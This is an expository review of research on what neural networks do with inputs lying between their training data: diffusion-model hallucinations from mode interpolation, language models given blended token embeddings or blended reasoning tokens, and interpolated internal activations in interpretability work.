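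Other teams disagree about how well the detector works. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) searched for the detector's best settings and used it to discard the most suspicious 10% of images. For images of hands, this reduced the number of faulty images by 9%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. If they didn't replace the discarded images, discarding 10% at random would have worked just as well. The poor result may be because they generated the images in only 25 steps, which gave the detector few predictions to compare.

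*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) found the detector highly effective on 128 generated hands, using 40 steps and the range that worked best for those images. A rival measure did slightly better. It makes 32 small changes to the starting noise and checks how much the final images differ, which takes far more computation because the whole model runs each time.

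Sobieski and colleagues' best detector estimates how many independent ways the model could vary the finished image. Faulty hands scored higher, as if the number of fingers were one more thing that could vary. The researchers describe mode interpolation as a partial explanation, and their results fit with that. The estimate can be too high for reasons other than the image lying between two modes.

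A sampler may detect a faulty image without being able to repair it. *RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that checks for abrupt changes in the score around each half-finished image and adjusts the next step when it finds one. With a very sensitive threshold, it flagged 165 of 169 faulty hands. On faces, it flagged 29 of 40 faulty images but improved only 9 of them.

Filtering is also useful when a model trains on another model's output. Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on samples from the one before, so one model's out-of-distribution samples became training data for the next. The share of pictures with repeated shapes grew rapidly, and after 20 rounds the 25 Gaussian modes had almost merged into one. Discarding suspicious samples before each round slowed the deterioration.

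### Making the score steeper

If the learned score is too smooth, one can try to sharpen it during sampling. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, borrow a trick for sharpening peaks in a curve, which is to subtract a multiple of its second derivative:

sharpened score = score − α · (second derivative of score).

Just to the right of the midpoint between two modes, the score is positive and its slope is decreasing, so its second derivative is negative and subtracting it strengthens the push to the right. On the left, the signs are reversed, so the subtraction strengthens the push to the left. Near the modes, the score is almost a straight line, so its second derivative is close to zero and subtracting it barely changes the score.

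Sharpening reduced the number of samples between modes, out of 100,000, from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. On the shapes, the share of pictures with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank, noisy pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good pictures stayed at 92%, so sharpening moved samples out of the gap without turning them into valid pictures.

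#### Guidance towards the nearest kind

Triaridis and colleagues sharpen the score only in directions that lead to errors. Their method, Dynamic Guidance, uses a separate classifier trained on noisy images. At each step the classifier picks the most probable class for the half-finished image, and the sampler adds a push towards it:

guided score = score + λ · (gradient of the log-probability of that class),

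where λ here is the strength of the push, not a mixing weight. The chosen class can change from one step to the next. In ordinary classifier guidance, the user fixes the class at the start, which can force an image towards a distant mode.

The two Gaussian modes show why this works. Treat each mode as a class. To the right of the midpoint, a perfect classifier picks the right-hand mode, and the gradient of its log-probability is a(1 − tanh(ax/s²))/s². Adding this to the true score with λ = 1 cancels the tanh and leaves

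(a − x)/s²,

which is the score of the right-hand mode alone. The 0.005-wide switch becomes an instant jump at the midpoint. A real classifier is also a neural network and may itself be too smooth, so the effect will be less clean in practice.

In Triaridis and colleagues' own tests, Dynamic Guidance reduced the number of faulty images by 73% to 74% on two sets of shapes and by 45% on images of hands. They also adapted it to Stable Diffusion 2.1 by having a second model replace a vague prompt, such as "a horse in a field", with a more specific one during generation. In a study with 18 people, the share of images they judged faulty fell from 52.7% to 45.3%.

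Sobieski and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain on hands. In their comparison, 29.3% of hands were faulty without guidance and 29.7% with it. On a grid of Gaussians, guidance reduced the share of samples more than three standard deviations from any mode from 20.2% to 11.1%, compared with 1.1% for a perfect model. The two teams used different diffusion models and numbers of steps, so neither result is conclusive. Notably, though, guidance helped on the Gaussian grid, where mode interpolation is well established, but not on hands.

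Their own method, which steers each image towards having fewer possible variations, reduced the share of faulty hands to 9.0%. On Stable Diffusion XL, a much larger model, the share fell from 77.1% to 53.1%, but they had chosen a prompt that often produced bad hands and tested only 64 images. They also found no single setting that worked for every image.

#### Steepness as part of training

Bhosale and colleagues instead change the training by adding a loss penalty that shrinks as the score gets steeper, which encourages the network to learn sharp changes. Measuring the steepness directly would take too much computation for images, so they estimate it from a variance that the network also learns to predict. They apply the penalty everywhere because nobody knows in advance where the gaps are.

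They tested it on two kinds of model, one that removes noise from pixels and one that works on compressed images. Besides hands and shapes, they used pictures of playing cards and chessboards. Software can check whether the cards are correct and the chess positions are legal. The table gives the share of faulty images.

| Data | Pixels: standard | Pixels: with penalty | Compressed: standard | Compressed: with penalty |
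|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Chessboards | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty reduced errors in every case, but usually much less for models that work with compressed images, as many well-known image generators do. If the penalty is too strong, it outweighs the rest of the loss and errors increase again. Error rates aren't directly comparable across studies. For standard models trained on the shapes, they range from about 5% in Aithal's study to 29.5% here, partly because Bhosale and colleagues also counted shapes in the wrong place as errors.

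### When an in-between sample is wanted

The smoothing that puts samples in the gaps may also be what allows a diffusion model to produce anything new. Chen stresses that a sampler using the exact score of the training set can only return training images. That score treats every training image as a separate mode with no width. In their control, Aithal and colleagues instead used the true score of the distribution behind the training data, which nobody has for photographs. Making a learned score steeper could therefore bring it closer to the true score, or just closer to the one that reproduces training images.

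Chen trained small networks on points evenly spaced around a circle. Smoothing placed the samples on nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. With 8 points on a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side is 0.92 from the centre, clearly off the circle. With 32 points it is 0.995, and almost any sample would look like real data. Interpolation is therefore a better guess when the training points are closer together. Chen's theory covers only evenly spaced points on a line and very simple networks, though he saw similar behaviour on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions.

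Distance from the training data doesn't by itself determine whether an in-between photograph is realistic. Triaridis and colleagues note that a skin tone between those of two training hands is realistic, but a position between two arrangements of fingers may give the wrong number of fingers. A hand with two thumbs can be a mixture of the back of a left hand and the back of a right hand. Their method relies on someone choosing classes that separate the hands but not the skin tones.

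The training data may not determine which combinations are allowed. Suppose the shapes dataset contained every combination except the one with all three shapes. A picture with all three would be a valid new combination if the rule is that each shape appears independently, but an error if the rule is that no picture has more than two shapes. Both rules fit the training data, so we can't use any property of the learned score to determine which one is correct.

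This makes remedies that remove samples from the gaps risky for some uses. Chandran and colleagues say theirs is less suitable for open-ended discovery, such as designing new proteins, where a doubtful candidate may be worth refining. Dynamic Guidance can also narrow the range of images, since it favours classes that the classifier recognises easily. Bhosale and colleagues say it causes mode collapse, in which a generator stops producing some kinds of data. They cite its recall on ImageNet (the share of real images that resemble something the model can generate), which was 0.23, compared with 0.51 for their own method. But the model to which Triaridis and colleagues applied Dynamic Guidance had a recall of only 0.26 without guidance, so most of the difference seems to come from the models rather than the remedy.

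Chess lets researchers count errors and new combinations separately, because the rules are known and there are vastly more legal positions than training images. Bhosale and colleagues sorted generated boards into illegal positions, exact copies of training positions, and legal positions not in the training data. For the model that works on compressed images, their penalty reduced the share of illegal boards and increased the share of new legal ones. So a steeper score doesn't necessarily lead to copying, at least where software can check every image.

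## What do language models do with embeddings between tokens?

A diffusion model can end up in gaps in its training data without deliberate intervention, but a language model processing ordinary text never receives an embedding between tokens. Its token list is fixed, and only the embeddings of those tokens appear in training. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 50,257 token embeddings, each a list of 4,096 numbers. The software looks up the embedding for each token in the text, then performs arithmetic that works equally well on other vectors of the same length. A vector halfway between two token embeddings therefore produces a full set of next-token probabilities, just as a token's own embedding does.

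Because the arithmetic is also continuous, we know without running an experiment that a small enough change in the vector changes the probabilities only slightly. Experiments can show how steeply the output changes along a path and whether it makes sense in the middle.

### From apples to bananas

Marro and colleagues tested blended embeddings with several prompts in six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. As the blend moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer to "Are ___ red?" changed smoothly from "yes" to "no", while its answer to "Are ___ a fruit?" was "yes" at every point. When they asked for the word to be repeated, the only likely outputs were related to apples or bananas, so the blend did not correspond to some third word.

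The fruit result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because a model might answer "yes" to "Are ___ a fruit?" whatever is in the gap. A random vector in the gap would be a good control, but Marro and colleagues don't report one.

Marro and colleagues' most striking prompt was "The most common colour for ___ is". In Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2, an embedding partway between "apples" and "bananas" gave the answer "green", rather than the red of apples or the yellow of bananas. They conclude that these models contain knowledge of a fruit between the two with its own colour. A simpler explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green. Suppose a model gives apples a 50% chance of red, 40% of green and 10% of yellow, and gives bananas 50% yellow, 40% green and 10% red. The average is 40% green, 30% red and 30% yellow, so green becomes the top answer without any intermediate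 fruit. The top answer alone can't distinguish these explanations.

They then ran a larger test with 50 pairs of objects. For each pair they wrote four yes/no questions: one about a property that both objects have, one about a property that neither has, one about a property that only the first has, and one about a property that only the second has. This gave 200 questions per model, though they had to drop those where the two objects took up different numbers of tokens. They measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at 40 steps along each path. The table gives the steepest change on the scale where 1 is perfectly even and about 40 is a jump within one step. It also gives the share of questions for which the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 5 percentage points outside the range between its endpoint values.

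| Model | Usable questions | Steepest change (average) | Went outside the endpoints' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 148 | 5.0 | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 68 | 9.0 | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 168 | 5.1 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 168 | 5.4 | 10% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 68 | 9.3 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 7.4 | 23% |

The average steepness over all the questions is 6.2. If the output follows an S-shaped curve, this means it goes from 10% to 90% of its total change within about 18% of the path, so the transitions are smooth but fairly quick. The average is only a rough guide because many questions have the same answer at both ends, and for those the measure reflects small fluctuations within a narrow range.

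In about a fifth of the questions, the probability at some point between the two endpoints fell outside the range of the endpoints' own probabilities. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If the question is whether a fruit can be eaten raw, a dip in the probability of "yes" halfway between apples and bananas is a mistake, because the answer is yes for both. Marro and colleagues don't separate such questions from the rest.

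These results bear on whether a model is reliable in the sense that its output changes predictably, not in the sense that its answers are correct. Marro and colleagues kept questions with debatable answers because they were interested only in how the output varied.

A test on logical operators comes closer to having correct answers. AND is true if both inputs are true, and OR is true if at least one is. They agree when both inputs are true, so any blend of them should also give "true". They disagree when only one input is true, so a probability in between is defensible. Marro and colleagues blended AND with OR, XOR and NAND, and OR with NOR, and found "fuzzy" operators best described by fractional truth values. But the models often got even the unblended operators wrong, so the test shows little about whether blending causes errors.

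#### Half a word

Marro and colleagues also shortened words instead of blending them. A transformer combines information from earlier tokens in a weighted sum, a step called attention. The researchers gave each token a duration, normally 1, and multiplied its weight in the sum by that duration. They also moved the following tokens closer to close the gap left by a shortened token.

They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they shortened the duration of the four "apple" tokens, the answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Over 200 counting tasks, the six models produced on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration made no difference. In a weighted sum, four identical tokens with half the weight contribute the same as two with full weight, so the model receives something a lot like two apples, although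 positions and later layers complicate this.

Shortening one number in an addition often made the models treat it as a single digit. In "24 and 13", for example, Llama 2's prediction for the first digit of the sum changed from 3 to 2, which fits 24 + 1 or 24 + 3. Among sums whose first digit a model originally predicted correctly, this happened in 79% of cases without any unrelated digit becoming the top prediction. The figure for Llama 3 was only 26%, presumably because it represents a two-digit number as one token, so shortening the number can't remove just one of its digits.

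### What GPT-J "defines" where there is no word

Yes/no questions reveal little about how a model interprets a blend. In *Mapping the semantic void*, the forum user mwatkins (2023) used a more open prompt, "A typical definition of ___ would be", and filled the blank with vectors that belong to no token. This post and the later ones in the series are informal explorations in which mwatkins identified themes by reading the outputs, and they are best treated as a source of ideas to test.

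The embeddings of GPT-J's tokens are about 2 units from the origin, and nearly all of them are about 1 unit from their mean, which is 1.72 units from the origin. Any single Gaussian cloud centred away from the origin looks like this in many dimensions. Commenters pointed this out to mwatkins, who had first pictured a ring-like region where two shells overlap, and mwatkins accepted it. The distances fit this explanation, because if each token's departure from the mean is roughly perpendicular to the mean, its distance from the origin should be √(1.72² + 1²) = 1.99. Two tokens picked at random are 1.42 units apart on average, as expected if their departures from the mean are also perpendicular to each other.

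#### Along the line between two tokens

In the second post, *Mapping the semantic void II*, mwatkins took ten words that GPT-J defined well, such as "London", "broccoli" and "radio", and moved from each word's embedding to every other's in ten steps. The definition usually switched from one word to the other about halfway. Between "radio" and "laundry", for example, GPT-J gave the same definition of a broadcast medium at the first four points and variations on broadcasting at the next two. It then described a place where people buy and sell things, a place where clothes are washed, and finally the act of washing.

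Definitions that combined both words were rare. The definition halfway from "Laos" to "trumpet" was an instrument of the trumpet family from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia, and the one just past halfway from "purple" to "trumpet" was a trumpet-shaped flower, usually red or purple. In other cases, the definition at the border was unrelated to either word. The definition between "London" and "radio" was a place where people drink and socialise, and the one between "purple" and "radio" was a person who is not a member of a particular group.

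mwatkins describes a hard border between the words, which seems to contradict the smooth changes that Marro and colleagues found. But mwatkins always took the most probable next token. With that setting, a shift from 51% to 49% in one early token can replace the whole definition, so a gradual change in the probabilities would look like a sudden switch.

Another experiment by mwatkins suggests why the definitions at the border are sometimes so vague. He moved each of the ten embeddings straight towards the mean of all the embeddings. The model defined "broccoli" as a vegetable until the vector was about 0.53 units from the mean, and then as a member of the British royal family. For most of the other words, too, the specific definition gave way to a generic one, usually about a person who is a member of a group, at around 0.45 to 0.6 units. At the midpoint between two tokens, each token contributes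 half its usual offset from the mean, or about 0.5 units, so both words are close to the point where they would lose their definitions if they were alone.

#### Away from all tokens

Random vectors produce quite different definitions from blends. mwatkins sampled 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the mean. At the distance where the real tokens are, almost all the definitions were about group membership, power over others, states of being or the ability to do something. Blends of "radio" and "laundry" are somewhat closer to the mean, but most of them still gave a recognisable definition of one word or the other. A blend keeps much of the direction of its endpoints, and direction evidently matters more than distance.

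Farther out, at 5 to 10 units, the definitions became more varied, and many described small round objects or holes. Beyond about 500 units, nearly all were about people who share some characteristic. mwatkins tentatively called this a primitive ontology, arranged in layers around the mean.

Commenters objected that layer normalisation explains at least part of the result. Transformers such as GPT-J repeatedly rescale the vectors they work on, by subtracting the average of the coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation, so a vector 500 units long has a different length when it reaches the attention step. One commenter suggested how this could produce generic definitions. An early layer might add a fixed-size mark to the vector to identify it as the word to define, and a later layer might detect that mark. If the embedding is enormous, rescaling would shrink the mark to almost nothing,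 the later layer would fail to detect it, and the model would produce the kind of definition it gives when there is no particular word to define. The commenter had not tested this.

mwatkins replied with a prompt that asks for the definition of an empty pair of quotation marks. It uses only ordinary tokens, yet GPT-J's answer was again a person who is a member of a group. In a later post, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, mwatkins argued that this rules out a central role for layer normalisation. That doesn't follow. The commenter's explanation is that the model behaves as if there were no word to define, and with empty quotation marks there really is none, so the two should give similar answers. The result therefore fits the layer normalisation account at least as well as it fits the idea of an ontology.

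 The result therefore fits the layer normalisation account at least as well as it fits the idea of an ontology.

The same post repeats the random-vector experiment on fifteen other open models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA and Mistral. Group membership was the most common theme in their definitions. Eight of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, produced an identical definition, describing someone outside the Mormon church. One commenter attributed this to always choosing the most probable token, which tends to build long phrases out of obvious next words. When mwatkins instead asked GPT-J what a vector means "according to the dictionary", vectors near the mean gave "to be" or "to become" rather than group membership. The themes may therefore reflect how definitions usually begin more than anything stored at those points in the embedding space.

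Layer normalisation changes blends much less than it changes these distant vectors, because a blend is already almost as long as a token. The midpoint of two GPT-J tokens is about 1.86 units from the origin, compared with 1.99 for a token. But rescaling can't undo the way blending dilutes what distinguishes each token from the mean embedding. In a single token, this difference from the mean is about half as long as the whole embedding, while at the midpoint each token's share of it is only 27% as long as the blend.

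### No smooth surface between the tokens

If token embeddings lay on a smooth surface, it might be possible to find a path between two words that stayed on it. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (NeurIPS 2025) tests each token separately, with the null hypothesis that the token's neighbourhood is fairly flat and smooth.

The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of the chosen one. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the count grows as r^d, so doubling the distance multiplies the count by four on a sheet and by eight in a solid. Plotting the log of the count against log r should then give a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly, the test rejects a smooth surface. A second version allows the slope to fall with distance, as it would for a rope, which has three dimensions up close but looks like a line from afar. Only a rise in the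 slope counts against this looser structure.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a smooth surface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

These rejections, which the researchers call frequent, amount to about 0.1% of each vocabulary. A test at the 0.001 level would reject the same share by chance without a correction for testing thousands of tokens. The researchers say the p-values in their summary include this correction, and the smallest are around 10⁻⁸, so chance can't explain all the rejections. The looser structure had fewer rejections, with at most 19 in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

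One irregular token is enough to show that the whole set is not a smooth surface. The researchers stress that a failure to reject smoothness is uninformative, so the neighbourhoods of the other 99.9% of tokens may or may not be smooth. The estimated dimensions also vary widely between tokens. In Mistral, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 9 or less at short distances, and another quarter have 220 or more.

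The researchers expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable responses. They prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities carry through to the output of almost any transformer. One condition is that the response must be long enough, at least 97 tokens for Mistral. They do not measure whether responses are less stable.

For blends, this result matters mainly when choosing a path between embeddings. Near a token with an irregular neighbourhood, there is no smooth surface to follow, so there is no particular reason to expect a straight line or an arc to pass through meaningful points. The model is still continuous, however, so moving an embedding slightly in such a neighbourhood can't make the output jump.

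### Reasoning with blended tokens

Soft Thinking relies on blends for thousands of steps in a row, feeding back the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings at each one. Zhang and colleagues justify this with an approximation. Suppose a model is about to write either token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4. To find the overall probability of some final answer y, one should work out its probability after each token and take the average:

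P(y) = 0.6 · P(y | A) + 0.4 · P(y | B).

Over a long chain of reasoning, the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues replace the average of the two results with a single result for the averaged token:

P(y) ≈ P(y | 0.6A + 0.4B).

They repeat this at every step, so one pass replaces a separate pass for each path. The replacement is exact if the output changes linearly between A and B. For example, suppose the blend is 60% A and 40% B, and y has a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The true average is 0.58, and a model that responded linearly would give the same value for the blend.

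Wu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's response to a blend of tokens was far from linear. It nearly always matched the response to the most heavily weighted token alone, which in the example would give about 0.9 instead of 0.58. Some of this agreement is trivial, because at many steps a model is almost certain of the next token, so that token makes up nearly all of the blend. Wu and colleagues therefore also picked out steps where the two leading tokens led to different continuations, and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand.

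To see what happened inside the model, they used the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into token predictions as if it came from the last layer. In the first two or three layers, both tokens' predictions became more prominent. After that, the lighter token's share declined, and eventually all of the heavier token's leading predictions were among the blend's. The model seems to begin with both continuations and then drop one.

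The steepness that Marro and colleagues measured is consistent with this. On an S-shaped curve with their average steepness and a switch at the midpoint, a 60/40 blend would be 92% of the way to the endpoint with more weight. Their models and prompts were different, so this is only a rough check.

#### Scores without training

Zhang and colleagues reported that blending, without extra training, raised accuracy on three maths tests and one science test. The table gives the averages.

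| Model | Ordinary sampling | Always the most probable token | Blended tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84% | 84.68% | 86.32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32% | 77.68% | 83.03% |

QwQ's reasoning was also 11.6% shorter with blending. But about two-thirds of each model's accuracy gain comes from one test, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. QwQ's score there rose from 76.88% to 83.33%, a gain of about two problems.

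Wu and colleagues used Zhang's software for the tests in which blending lowered accuracy. For each of their three models, more than half of the lost points came from the three coding tests. For Skywork-OR1-32B the share was about five-sixths, and its maths scores hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call the greedy pitfall. If the model follows the token with the most weight in every blend, blending amounts to always choosing the most probable token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. The reasoning traces support this, since blending produced traces that overlapped much more with those from always choosing the top token than ordinary samples did. The scores support it less consistently. For the DeepSeek model, blending scored within 0.6 points of always choosing the top token and more than 6 points below sampling, but for QwQ it scored slightly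 closer to sampling.

To prevent a collapse into repetition, Zhang and colleagues added a rule called Cold Stop. At each step it computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p ln p,

which is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens but only 0.06 for a 99-to-1 choice. If the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, the software ends the reasoning and asks for the answer. Zhang and colleagues present this as protection against out-of-distribution inputs, but when the entropy is low the blend is nearly a single token, so the input is about as ordinary as it can be. The rule catches a symptom of collapse, the model's growing certainty about its own repetitions, and not the unfamiliar inputs that may have led to it.

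#### Adding randomness

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to randomise the weights. For each token i with probability pᵢ, the Gumbel-softmax method draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed bell-like distribution with a long upper tail, and sets

weightᵢ = e^((gᵢ + ln pᵢ)/τ) / Σ e^((gₖ + ln pₖ)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens k. A small τ puts almost all the weight on one token, and a larger one spreads it out. Suppose A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.0, and τ is 0.5. B then gets a weight of 0.69, although A was more probable.

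With this method, each token's chance of getting the largest weight equals its original probability, so B gets the largest weight 40% of the time. If the model mostly follows the token with the largest weight, randomised blending is close to ordinary sampling with small amounts of the other tokens mixed in. Wu and colleagues report that it beat both plain blending and ordinary sampling on their benchmarks. The improvement over plain blending would be expected from the greedy pitfall, but any improvement over sampling would have to come from the small amounts of other tokens.

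#### Training on blends

Randomness also makes it possible to train a model on its own blended reasoning. Zheng and colleagues adapt a kind of reinforcement learning that generates several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Plain blending makes the same choice every time, so the attempts would barely differ. The adapted method, SofT-GRPO, uses Gumbel noise to vary them, and Zheng and colleagues claim that it outperforms the same kind of training with ordinary tokens.

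They say untrained models can process blends because all blends lie within the convex hull of the embeddings. Yet they also link the method's limits to a collapse in which reasoning degrades or repeats when the model receives out-of-distribution blends. A blend can be inside the hull and still be out of distribution, so being inside the hull can't be the reason that blending works. The dominance of the heaviest token is a better explanation, because a model that treats most blends as slightly altered versions of a familiar token has to handle little that is new.

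Other methods abandon tokens more completely. Zhang and colleagues describe COCONUT, which trains a model to take its final vector from one step as its input at the next. They say this works best in models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters, which typically use the same embeddings for input and output, so training can align the input and output vectors. In larger models the mismatch is hard to remove even with extensive retraining, which may also make the model forget what it had learned. Diffusion language models go further and, as Marro and colleagues note, generate vectors that need not correspond to individual tokens. For models trained in this way, a vector between two tokens is an ordinary input, and results from GPT-J or Llama 3 are a poor guide to how they will handle it.

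## What happens when a model's internal activations are interpolated?

Researchers can blend two activations partway through a model's computation, after it has begun to combine the words of its prompt. They use activation patching, replacing one internal vector during a run and observing how the output changes. For example, a model that reads "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he". If replacing the vector at "king" with one from a sentence about a queen changes the continuation to "she", the vector at that point carries the subject's gender. The replacement can also be a blend of the two vectors.

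### A jump between two flat stretches

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, predicted that small changes to a real activation would barely affect the output. They based this on the theory that networks store more features than their vectors have dimensions. The features would then interfere slightly with each other, and a network would benefit from correcting small errors. They tested the prediction in GPT-2 small on 10-token texts by gradually moving the last token's vector, early in the network, from one real activation to another. The output changed little at first, then jumped.

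Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended this to two families of open models, OLMo and Qwen2, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For two prompts, let A and B be the residual stream vectors at the last token after the first layer. The function F runs the rest of the model on the first prompt, with whatever vector one inserts at that position, and returns the last layer's vector. The distance from the original output is

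d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and α is the share of B, so α = 1 − λ. They calculated this at 50 evenly spaced values of α and divided by d(1), so that each curve goes from 0 to 1.

The first tests used a few hand-picked prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", for which the model's top next-word predictions were "quiet" and "a" respectively. The curve for this pair was flat near both ends, with a sharp jump between them. For prompts with similar endings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was almost straight.

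Janiak and colleagues then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, and the curve for OLMo-7B kept steepening after the one for the smaller OLMo-1B had stopped. In untrained models, the curves were nearly straight, so models learn the flat stretches during training. Blending after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception.

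The curve's steepest slope is measured on the scale that Marro and colleagues used for blended embeddings, where 1 means the output changes evenly along the path. Some pairs in Qwen2-0.5B had slopes above 10. On an S-shaped curve that reaches a slope of 10 at its midpoint, the output makes less than 2% of its total change in the first 40% of the path.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. To see their shape, they coloured the plane through three activations by how closely the output matched the output for each one. In OLMo-7B, the colours blended gradually before training and formed solid patches with sharp borders by the end of it. (Only about a fifth of each map lies inside the triangle formed by the three activations, so most of the points are not blends in the strict sense.)

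The regions are much larger than the pieces on which a network is roughly linear. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B alone, hundreds or thousands of units typically had a different sign at the two ends of a path, but the output appeared to jump only once. Counting how many units switch on or off is therefore a poor way to estimate how often the output changes noticeably.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but their larger test supports only a narrower claim about the last token. Among the book passages, pairs with slopes below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different ones. One of the smooth pairs was a passage about a furniture sale and a passage about a song, both ending in "the". After a single layer, the vector at the last token probably still depends mostly on that token, so A and B would be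 close together for such pairs, and any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance.

#### What the jump means

Even the far end of the path, B, doesn't always correspond to an ordinary input. Prompts that differ only in their last word produce the same vectors at every earlier token, so inserting B reproduces the second prompt's computation exactly. But with unrelated passages, the model receives B at the last token and the first passage's vectors at the other nine. The flat stretch near B then shows that the output is stable there, but not that it matches the output for the second passage. The hand-picked pairs provide better evidence, with the difference between the scores of the two leading predictions following the same kind of curve.

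A model with stable regions gives most blends an output that closely resembles one endpoint's. The output is therefore predictable, but it can still be wrong. If one prompt leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one, blends on the second prompt's side of the jump will consistently produce the wrong answer. Sometimes neither endpoint's answer suits the blend. For example, a model that jumps from "hot" to "cold" may never output "lukewarm", even where that would be the sensible answer.

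Not every activation-like vector has a stable region around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The artificial activations resembled real ones in a test of how sensitive the output was to changes in them, but lacked the stable regions that surround real activations.

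### How short is a blended activation?

Janiak and colleagues argue that most blends of two activations stay close to the usual vector length because normalisation layers keep activations near a sphere and the space has many dimensions. But having many dimensions is a reason to expect shorter blends, because it makes unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular. The midpoint of two such vectors would have only about 71% of the usual length.

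Their remark could still be true, since real activations may share a large common component. GPT-J's token embeddings share one, so two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.75, and their midpoint has 93% of the usual length. But Janiak and colleagues report no cosines for their own models, so the remark remains unchecked.

A blend's length may matter less here than in an image generator, because each layer of a transformer rescales its input before using it. But the layer adds its result to the original, unscaled vector, so later layers have more influence on a shortened blend. For example, an addition of length 1 is 10% of a vector of length 10, but 14% of one of length 7.1.

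But shortening alone probably doesn't cause the jump. An untrained model's embeddings are random, so they should be nearly perpendicular and their blends especially short, yet the untrained model's curves were almost straight.

### Patches that leave the natural distribution

Researchers often replace part of one activation with the same part of another to find out which part carries a piece of information. If the parts are coordinates, this is a blend in which each coordinate has its own mixing weight of 0 or 1. Unlike an ordinary blend, this kind can produce a point outside the convex hull of the natural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the example of natural activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives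 (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The ordinary midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is inside. They prove that the only convex shape for which swapping coordinates never produces a point outside is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

They then tested three common methods on language models:

- adding the difference between the average activations of two conditions, in Llama 3 8B;
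- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, in the same model;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a search for the part of a vector that carries a chosen variable and then swaps that part between prompts, in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Grant and colleagues compared the patched vectors with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. With all three methods they tested, the patched vectors diverged from natural ones, lying farther from them than two sets of natural vectors did from each other. Because this distance compares whole sets, it doesn't measure how often an individual patch leaves the natural distribution.

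#### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence from natural activations has no effect on the next layer. If that layer uses only the sum of two coordinates, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second doesn't change its output, however unnatural the resulting vector is. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, at least for claims about what the layer computes. They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and so produces misleading evidence about how the model works.

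Their example is a network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network predicts class A when the three outputs add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. The natural vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Unit 3 outputs 0 for all four vectors.

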